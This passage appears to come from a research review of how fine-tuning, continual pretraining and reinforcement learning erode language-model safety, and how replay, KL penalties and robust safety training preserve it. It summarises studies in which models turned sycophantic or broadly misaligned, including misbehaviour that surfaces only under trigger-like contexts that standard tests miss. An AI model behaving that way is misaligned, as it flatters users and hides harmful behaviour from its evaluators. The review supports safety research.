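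The number of tasks is a less convincing explanation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on three tasks and Alssum and colleagues on one, but Mistral was already unsafe before the first task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained more aggressively, with a learning rate four times as high and LoRA settings that scaled the weight update by 2, compared with 0.5 in the other study. But if harsher training had made DER fail, Llama and Gemma should have become less safe too.

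One part of the explanation is untested. Alssum and colleagues' results tables leave out the ASRs of their safety-trained models before fine-tuning, so they don't show how closely DER returned each model to its starting ASR. A direct test would run DER on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral twice, once as before and once after extra safety training, with the same tasks, judge and test requests.

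The two studies also seem to disagree about whether stored answers or stored logits give a lower ASR. Experience replay on stored answers had a much lower ASR than DER on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral, whereas SafeInstr, which also trains on stored answers, had a slightly higher ASR than DER on Alssum and colleagues' Llama 2. The starting model again matters, because if it gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, copying its logits and training on the stored refusal teach almost the same behaviour, and stored answers no longer have an advantage.

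The rest of the difference in results may come from how strongly each method applies replay. SafeInstr mixes its safety examples into the customer's data, where they make up about 5% of the total, while DER uses a separate loss term that a developer can make as strong as needed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also gave stored answers a separate term. The two versions of DER are hard to compare because Alssum and colleagues sum the squared differences in the penalty, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average them over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same weight would make the summed penalty 32,000 times as strong.

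### A comparison in which replay did worst

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found almost the opposite order. It fine-tuned three models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal or financial data, with three random seeds for each combination. It compared plain fine-tuning with replay, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and merging in half of a separately trained safety update. Two of the models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, already refused most harmful requests.

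In those two models, replay raised ASR by an average of 9.6 points compared with plain fine-tuning. DPO barely changed it, and merging raised it by 1.3 points. The largest increase from replay was 44.7 points, in Gemma after medical training.

The stored answers are the most likely cause of the replay method's failure. They came from a general collection of preferred chatbot answers, most of which help the user while relatively few refuse. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on such answers alone, ASR rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. The replay models also trained on over four times as much legal and financial data as the others, which could have done some of the damage but can't explain the medical result, where every method used the same 9,502 examples. Paramkusham named the method "dark_er" after DER, but it replays text and stores no logits, so its failure isn't evidence against DER.

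The test was also unfair to DPO. Its training loss stayed at about 0.693, the value for a model that can't distinguish the better answer from the worse one, so the model had learned almost nothing from the comparisons. The results for merging depended heavily on how the program combined the two updates. An earlier version, which merged LoRA's two thin matrices separately instead of adding the full weight changes, raised ASR by 9.1 points.

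The variation between runs is the most useful result for judging other comparisons. With replay on financial data, three Gemma models that differed only in their random seed had ASRs of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found much less variation, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. Only repeated runs can show whether a single result is reliable, and Alssum and colleagues' tables give one figure per method.

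Scoring errors can be just as misleading. Paramkusham counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. At first the program missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made Llama's attack success rate after legal training appear to be 70.2%. The corrected rate was 10.2%.

### What no comparison has controlled

A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of memory, but these experiments at most give each method the same number of stored examples. A set of 250 answers of 100 tokens each takes up about 50 kilobytes, while the logits for those answers take up about 1.6 gigabytes. A method that stores only text could keep thousands of times as many examples in the same space, although a larger buffer of refusals is not always better. LwF needs no safety examples, but it must either run the old model alongside the new one or save the old model's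 hidden states. EWC stores an importance estimate and an old value for every trained weight.

The methods also differ in computing time. A-GEM calculates a second gradient, DER processes stored examples alongside the new ones, and Refresh Learning adds an unlearning step to its replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado controlled for the number of updates in their replay experiments, but nobody has done this for the wider set of methods.

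The settings of each method may matter more than either. Alssum and colleagues kept the learning rate and number of passes fixed across tasks and models, which treats the methods alike but may suit some better than others. EWC and LwF each depend on the strength of a penalty, and Safe LoRA depends on a threshold that greatly affected Mistral's ASR in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test. Safe LoRA's poor result on Llama 2 could therefore be due to its threshold as much as to the method itself. Comparing the methods over a range of settings would show whether one gives a lower ASR than another at the same task score and over-refusal rate.

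Generative replay has not been tested against the other methods. Fang and colleagues compared GR-SAP's self-written safety examples with other sets of safety data, but not with DER, A-GEM or LwF. Self-written data could also be combined with DER, with the model writing the requests and a frozen copy supplying the logits.

Alssum and colleagues did not measure how well each method preserves ordinary skills, because safety was the only old task in their comparison. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how much models forget ordinary skills, but only for plain fine-tuning and three kinds of replay. To find out whether A-GEM or LwF protects refusal as well as it protects a skill, researchers would need to teach a model both, store examples of both where the method allows it, and then measure how much of each the model retains after training on the same new task.

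## Do truthfulness, fairness and other values survive as well as refusal?

Most experiments on preserving safety measure refusal because it is the easiest behaviour to test. Researchers can use existing sets of harmful requests, refusals resemble one another, and a single answer usually shows whether the model complied.

Other values are harder to measure than refusal. To call an answer dishonest, a tester has to know both the truth and whether the model knew it, or they may mistake ignorance for dishonesty. Unfairness may appear only when testers compare many answers. If a model recommends 60% of the applicants from one group and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another, testers need about 400 applicants from each group for a good chance of detecting the bias. To test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, they have to ask the same question with and without the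 user's opinion. Stability of character is hard to test because the character also has to hold up in situations that no list of test questions covers.

The remedies may also work better for refusal than for other values. Rehearsing a few stored refusals can protect many others because refusals are alike. Honest answers about a tax form and a medicine may have few words in common, so rehearsing one might do little to preserve the other.

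### Truthfulness scores under continual learning methods

Bach and colleagues, who select new-task examples by gradient size, also tested their models' truthfulness with TruthfulQA. After plain fine-tuning, the average scores over four tasks were 38.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 37.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.7% for Qwen3-4B. Training on examples with gradients near the median raised these to 42.5%, 41.5% and 42.8%. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients raised them further, to 50.2%, 45.5% and 48.6%.

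The table compares each method with plain fine-tuning, in percentage points. A good method has a negative number for attack success rate (ASR) and a positive one for TruthfulQA.

| Change from plain fine-tuning | Qwen2.5: ASR | Qwen2.5: TruthfulQA | Llama: ASR | Llama: TruthfulQA | Qwen3: ASR | Qwen3: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the data | −5.6 | +0.2 | −12.3 | +0.8 | −4.8 | +0.4 |
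| KL penalty | −3.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| EWC | −19.3 | −0.1 | −4.0 | +0.2 | −2.5 | +0.8 |
| O-LoRA | −20.2 | +4.7 | −20.9 | +2.2 | −9.8 | +2.6 |
| Gradients nearest the median | −26.5 | +4.3 | −25.9 | +3.7 | −10.6 | +3.1 |
| Smallest gradients | −28.3 | +12.0 | −30.9 | +7.7 | −13.6 | +8.9 |

The three methods that reduced ASR most also raised TruthfulQA scores most on every model, but the two measures did not always improve together. EWC halved Qwen2.5's ASR without improving its truthfulness. Switching from median to smallest gradients lowered the same model's ASR by only 1.8 points but raised its TruthfulQA score by 7.7, a gain that measuring refusal alone would have missed.

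During plain fine-tuning, Llama's refusal also weakened and partly recovered, while its truthfulness stayed about the same. Its attack success rate had a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to changes from one training stage to the next. Its TruthfulQA score varied by only 0.7 points.

Bach and colleagues do not report TruthfulQA scores for the starting models, so it is unclear how much truthfulness any method preserved. Qwen2.5 could have lost nothing or a good deal to reach a score of 50.2%. Scores published elsewhere can't settle this, because TruthfulQA's several scoring methods give quite different results. For refusal, Qwen2.5's starting ASR was 2.1% in a separate experiment, so the model lost some safety even with the smallest-gradient method, which had an ASR of 8.4%.

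The examples with the smallest gradients have long answers, much like those a chat model would write itself. Training on them probably changes the model little, which would preserve both truthfulness and refusal. This explanation is untested, and the evidence linking small gradients to truthfulness comes from this one study.

SafeAnchor doesn't show whether truthfulness and fairness survive as well as refusal, because Guo, Wu and Yiu average the scores for refusal, truthfulness and bias and don't report them separately, even in their appendices. Llama's average fell by 6.2 points over three tasks, which is a total of 18.6 points across the three measures, and all of that loss could have come from truthfulness or bias. SafeAnchor's protected directions come only from refusals and ordinary helpful answers, so the method does not directly aim to preserve truthfulness or fairness.

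Fairness may need protection at least as much as refusal does. In Ung and colleagues' experiments, the largest loss was on BBQ, the bias test. No one seems to have reported separate bias scores for gradient projection or gradient-based selection, so we don't know whether either method would prevent such a loss.

### When narrow training changes a model's character

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In the original example, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Forgotten safety training may be part of the cause, but the model also learns something harmful from the new data.

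Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared data mixing with several constraints on training in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked it eight general questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. They also measured how often the model gave harmful answers in the domain it was trained on. They used this as a proxy for learning the intended task, because a good defence should let a customer teach a model something unusual without changing the rest of its behaviour.

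The mixing methods added 270 harmless examples, or 5% of the training data. One version took them at random from WildGuardMix, a public collection. Another kept the random prompts but had the starting model write the answers. The third chose examples by the score

$$s = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's loss on an answer, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the starting model but not to the misaligned ones. The misaligned models had trained on other domains, so the selection did not depend on having seen the customer's data.

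The constraints were a KL penalty on changes to the output probabilities, a penalty on changes to the model's internal states, and a "persona vector". The persona vector is a direction associated with evil behaviour. It is added to the internal states during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and removed afterwards. The table averages the results over the four domains.

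| Qwen2.5-7B | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 5% random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% with self-written answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
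| Penalty on internal states | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

Mixing in ordinary examples removed most of the general misbehaviour without weakening the narrow behaviour. The KL penalty and the persona vector reduced misbehaviour on general questions about as much and kept the answers far more coherent, but they also suppressed much of what the training was meant to teach. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

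Adding more random data reduced misalignment further but made the model less coherent. With 1% added data, the model gave misaligned answers to 10.1% of general questions. When the added data equalled half of the training set, that rate fell to 0.4%, but incoherent answers rose to 26.4%. Incoherent answers stayed near 13% when the added examples were selected instead of random.

Kaczér and colleagues noticed that adding refusals, which made up many of the highest-scoring examples, led to more incoherent answers. After they filtered the refusals out, misaligned answers fell from 2.3% to 1.0% and incoherent ones from 17.0% to 13.4%. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same filter cut misaligned answers from 11.3% to 4.5%, though random examples did nearly as well, at 5.2%. A buffer that protects refusal well may therefore be a poor choice for protecting a model's general character.

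The team also tested harmless tasks, including an invented form of arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings. Plain fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy on this task and random mixing 28.5%, but with the KL penalty the model scored zero. The penalty discouraged the model from changing its old answers on the same data that required new ones. It did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

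### Why did mixing fail in another experiment?

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found mixing less effective in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data made the model's answers to general questions slightly worse. Giving them more weight in the loss improved those answers but weakened the medical behaviour the model was supposed to learn. A KL penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA did worse than most methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the team left it out of their charts.

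Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the customer's examples, so it opposed the new task directly. Azarbal and colleagues instead applied it to the separate set of good examples, which left the model freer to change its medical answers. Their version is therefore close to dark experience replay (DER).

The quality of the examples probably matters too. Mixing worked better when Azarbal and colleagues replaced their small set with a more varied collection of safety examples. They also used a stricter test than Kaczér and colleagues, counting any answer that scored below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, including mediocre advice that Kaczér and colleagues would not have counted because their threshold was 30 and applied only to coherent answers.

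### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Mixing in ordinary data can also hide bad behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That share rose to 25.0% when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

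That mixture had 10% good examples, a typical share for replay. Adding more helped surprisingly little. With 80% good examples and 20% insecure code, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the coding format was present. The model seems to have learned to behave differently depending on the context, which is easy when the good and bad examples look so different.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model's truthfulness score can therefore stay the same while its character changes in contexts the test does not cover.

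Training on good examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful answers. With the coding format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model and 20% or more in the mixed runs. The comparison with the mixed runs is not exact because the amounts of data differed. Such extensive retraining might also weaken the skill a customer paid for.

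*Conditional misalignment* studied harmful training data, so its rates do not apply to a model that learns ordinary mathematics. But it suggests a better way to test any remedy. After training a model on legal contracts, for example, developers should test its honesty and fairness in legal settings and in the format of the training data, as well as in general conversation.

Experiments on recovery need similar care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length explained most of the almost immediate recovery from emergent misalignment that a few good examples seemed to produce. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The same problem could affect refusal research, where ten short refusals can restore a near-perfect safety score. Length-matched examples would help show how much of that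 recovery reflects the content of the refusals.

### Sycophancy learned from correct answers

Azarbal and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether continual learning methods prevent sycophancy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so no training example required the model to disagree.

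The model became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic. It began to confirm wrong answers to mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(\text{confirms a wrong claim} \mid \text{answers correctly when asked directly}).$$

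This condition separates flattery from ignorance, since a model might agree with a wrong suggestion about the capital of Australia only because it has forgotten the right answer.

Each method used protective examples in which the assistant corrected a user's mistake about a capital city. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy. A KL penalty and a penalty on changes to the model's internal states were also promising. The uncertainty was large even with six runs per method, so this ranking may not hold.

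Safe LoRA performed badly. It relies on the difference between a model's chat and pretrained weights. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that this difference may represent refusal well but not resistance to sycophancy, since training the chat model to please users may itself have made it more sycophantic. A method that restores more of the chat model's behaviour could then restore its sycophancy too.

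Stored corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, but corrections about more distant topics did not. This result comes from one small model and one task. If it holds more widely, developers could not protect honesty in every field with examples from a single field.

### What would a buffer for a value contain?

A replay buffer for refusal can pair each harmful request with much the same answer. But a buffer for honesty would need many kinds of examples, such as admitting uncertainty, correcting a user, reporting a failed calculation and declining to invent a source. The right answer differs each time, so the model has to learn what the examples have in common.

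Azarbal and colleagues built a toy version of this problem. They taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a colour when given a position and a word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals and emotions. They then trained it on reversed colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples of one food word restored the answers for that word but not for other foods.

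With five words from a category, the improvement usually spread to the rest of that category and to other categories. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they are so similar to the words whose colours had changed. This suggests that the examples used to preserve a value should cover many topics and include extra ones close to the new task, where interference is likely to be greatest. However, experiments on refusal gave no clear reason to choose stored examples that resemble the new task, so the best way to choose them may depend on the disposition being preserved.

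A replay buffer that contained only corrections of users' mistakes might teach a model to contradict users who are right, much as a buffer of refusals makes a model refuse harmless requests. In the sycophancy experiment, the mathematics data supplied many correct claims for the model to confirm. A general buffer would need correct claims of its own, preferably in pairs of examples that differ only in whether the user is right. For fairness, the pairs could differ only in the group a person belongs to, and testers would check that the answers match.

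Matching the starting model's probabilities is attractive here because there is no standard answer to store. It worked better than mixing when Azarbal and colleagues tried it on emergent misalignment. But, like DER, it would also preserve any flattery or bias in the starting model.

Stored examples might work better if the model also learned the reasons behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values, after pretraining but before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then generalise to different values, depending on the documents. A replay buffer could include such documents alongside example conversations. They studied how models first acquire values, and it seems nobody has yet tested whether replaying the documents would preserve those values through later fine-tuning.

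## Do the findings hold for larger models and other kinds of training?

Most experiments on preserving refusal used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and a few thousand training examples per task, and many trained only a LoRA adapter. Companies also adapt much larger models, continue pretraining on billions of tokens of new text, and teach skills through reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could make refusal easier or harder to preserve.

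### Larger models

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave safety training to Mistral and to Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and trained both with and without LoRA. Safety fell as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its starting model grew, but larger models kept more of their safety at the same divergence.

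Ji and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger models lose safety faster, but they fine-tuned on unsafe answers and tested models of at most 7 billion parameters. Size may therefore protect a model against accidental damage but not against data that teach harmful behaviour. The comparison at equal divergence also does not show whether the same data would change a large model as much as a small one.

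Results with LoRA may not carry over to training all the weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the same harmless examples both ways, and training all the weights damaged its refusals far more than LoRA did. A replay buffer that is large enough for LoRA could be too small for training all the weights.

### Replay in a 120-billion-parameter release

Locai Labs built Jupiter-N from Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and skill at using a computer terminal. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* lists about 116,000 training examples, each used once.

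| Training data | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 13% |
| Unmodified Nemotron's answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 7% |
| Unmodified Nemotron's worked reasoning | 2,060 | 2% |
| Terminal tasks | 30,000 | 26% |
| Welsh translations and chat | 57,500 | 49% |
| British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 3% |

The first three rows are replay. They make up 22% of the examples but less than 10% of the tokens, because the average terminal task is almost 20,000 tokens long. Training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so replay's share of the tokens used in training was higher if the program cut long examples short.

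Locai Labs chose the replay data to preserve chat, instruction following and reasoning, not refusal. It still tested safety with AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents that includes fraud and cyberattacks. Nemotron can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, so the developers ran some tests both ways.

| | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed, reasoning off | 78.6% | 73.4% |
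| Harmful tasks completed, reasoning on | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics, reasoning on | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Instruction following (IFEval), reasoning off | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Terminal tasks, reasoning on | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Welsh general knowledge, reasoning off | 56.0% | 61.3% |

Jupiter-N learned the new skills with no sign of becoming less safe. But Nemotron already completed more than half of the harmful tasks, so it had relatively little refusal to lose on this test. The improvement with reasoning on was fewer than two tasks out of 110, and the developers didn't report over-refusal.

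Locai Labs also didn't train the 120-billion-parameter model without replay. One pass with LoRA at a low learning rate is gentle training and might have preserved Nemotron's behaviour by itself. Locai Labs did test the data mixture with and without self-written replay on a 4-billion-parameter version of Nemotron. The instruction-following score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without replay and to 88.2% with it. Replay didn't help with mathematics, where the score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without it and to 81.1% with it. These results are only a rough guide because Locai Labs changed other settings between the runs and didn't measure safety.

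### Replay over billions of tokens

Continued pretraining updates a model on far more text than fine-tuning does. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. Old text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of every batch. They kept all the earlier text on disk, so the replay buffer had no fixed limit.

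They combined replay with Reptile, a method that periodically pulls the weights back towards an earlier state. After every $k = 500$ batches, the program sets

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_{t-k} + \epsilon\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-k}), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1,$$

which keeps a tenth of the movement since the last such update. For small learning rates, earlier theory shows that Reptile approximately minimises the loss while also increasing the dot products between gradients from different batches. Gradient projection corrects a conflict when it occurs, whereas Reptile is meant to lead the model to weights where there are fewer conflicts.

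The table shows the 6-billion-parameter model's loss on unseen text in each language at the end of training. Lower is better.

| | English | French | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Reptile only | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 50% replay | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
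| 50% replay and Reptile | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The benefits of Reptile and replay are roughly additive. Reptile alone lowered the average loss by 0.14 and 25% replay alone by 0.39, while together they lowered it by 0.56. Reptile with 25% replay also did better than 50% replay alone, using about two thirds of the computation. The team found similar results with a 1-billion-parameter model when they added Arabic and Japanese to the sequence. Abbes and colleagues concluded that 25% replay is a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% is not.

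These results cover only language loss and a few ability tests. They don't show whether safety behaviour was preserved, because average loss on ordinary text would hardly change if a model stopped refusing harmful requests.

The replay shares would also be impractical for refusals. At 25% replay, 100 billion new tokens come with about 33 billion old ones. A collection of 10,000 refusals with 100 tokens each contains 1 million tokens, so the model would train on each refusal about 33,000 times. A developer would need to give refusals a much smaller share or repeat the safety training afterwards.

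*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, including in models already trained to follow instructions. Penalising changes to the model's output probabilities on the replayed text worked better than ordinary training on that text. This resembles the advantage of dark experience replay (DER), but this result concerns general ability.

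### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from the scores of answers it writes itself. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model write several answers to each prompt, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call such data *on-policy* because they come from the current model.

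In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For supervised training, they used only the correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss means improvement.

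| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
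| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's comparison between answers, also forgot little, though they learned less. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to on-policy data. Supervised training on answers the starting model had written still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data.

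*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a related explanation, which is that a new task usually has many acceptable solutions and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models with 3 billion parameters.

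They then tested whether the algorithm itself affected forgetting. In the image experiment, they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions and trained the network on those labels with supervised learning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence explains only part of the forgetting.

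*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests one way that training on correct answers could cause forgetting. Supervised training teaches the style of the answers as well as their content. In a simplified mathematical model that predicts one token, fitting the style can change which answers the model treats as correct. This is consistent with Bach and colleagues' finding that training on harmless questions with very short answers was especially damaging to refusal.

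### Safety under reinforcement learning

These comparisons provide little direct evidence about refusal. Shenfeld and colleagues tested truthfulness as one of six older abilities but did not test refusal. In *Retaining by Doing*, two of the five tests behind each "loss elsewhere" figure measured safety, but the paper gives only the average of all five. A 5-point drop on both safety tests would leave that average unchanged if the other three scores each rose by about 3.3 points.

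*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) separately measured safety in models that had learned mathematics or coding through reinforcement learning. The rewards were based on something a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Across five sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by an average of 24.8 points after supervised training. These averages hide an important difference between starting models, which is visible on the largest set, 1,000 requests from BeaverTails.

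| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, reinforcement | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, reinforcement | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, reinforcement | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | Mathematics, reinforcement | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, reinforcement (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
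| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, reinforcement (second algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Only the mathematics model became safer after reinforcement learning, and it had answered most harmful requests before training. The other four runs ended with a higher rate of harmful answers, although only the 32-billion-parameter model's increase is clearly larger than chance would explain. On the four smaller sets of requests, that model's rate changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Reinforcement learning seems to have done much less damage than supervised training, but it did not fully preserve the safest model's behaviour.

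The comparison with supervised training isn't controlled. Other groups built and released the two supervised models using their own data, so the data could account for much of the difference.

Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays constant if an answer's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of its safety. The proof assumes an ideal model, in which training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to others. A mathematics reward is the same for every answer to a request for help making a weapon, so training would not change the ideal model's answers to that request. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

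The reward also matters, because on-policy training doesn't protect refusal from a reward that encourages the opposite behaviour. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO, an on-policy method, to make safety-trained models more helpful on 15,000 general prompts, all of the models became less safe. The reward favoured long, thorough answers, and the models also gave more detail in response to harmful requests.

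### Hardening a model before fine-tuning

Replay has to be done by whoever trains the model later, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't make other people mix refusals into their data. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead changed the original safety training so that ordinary fine-tuning would do less damage afterwards. They call the method Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO).

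Let $\pi$ be the model during safety training, $r$ the reward for an answer, and $Q$ any model that later fine-tuning might produce. FRPO looks for the model whose worst nearby version still earns a high reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The limit $\rho$ sets how far fine-tuning may move the model, on average over the training prompts. The last term keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before safety training. Trying every possible $Q$ would be impossible, but the inner problem has an exact solution. If $\lambda$ is treated as a setting to choose, FRPO replaces the average reward with

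$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

This expression gives extra weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training favours the second model because its average is higher, at 0.85. Under FRPO with $\lambda = 0.2$, the second model scores only 0.37, while the first still scores 0.8. The second model already gives some bad answers, so fine-tuning can easily make them more common. As $\lambda$ grows, FRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

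The team trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or on school mathematics, without any protection. After fine-tuning, the FRPO versions of both models, trained with $\lambda = 0.2$, refused more HarmBench requests than the GRPO versions, and Mistral benefited most on mathematics. The paper plots these refusal rates but does not give the numbers. Mistral scored 56.2% on mathematics after fine-tuning with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so FRPO did not preserve refusals by preventing the model from learning.

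FRPO also helped when the later training was itself reinforcement learning for helpfulness. Safety still declined, but models trained with a smaller $\lambda$ kept more of it and gained slightly less helpfulness, a trade-off that was absent from the mathematics test. The team measured general helpfulness but did not report an over-refusal rate after fine-tuning, so some of the extra refusals could be unnecessary.

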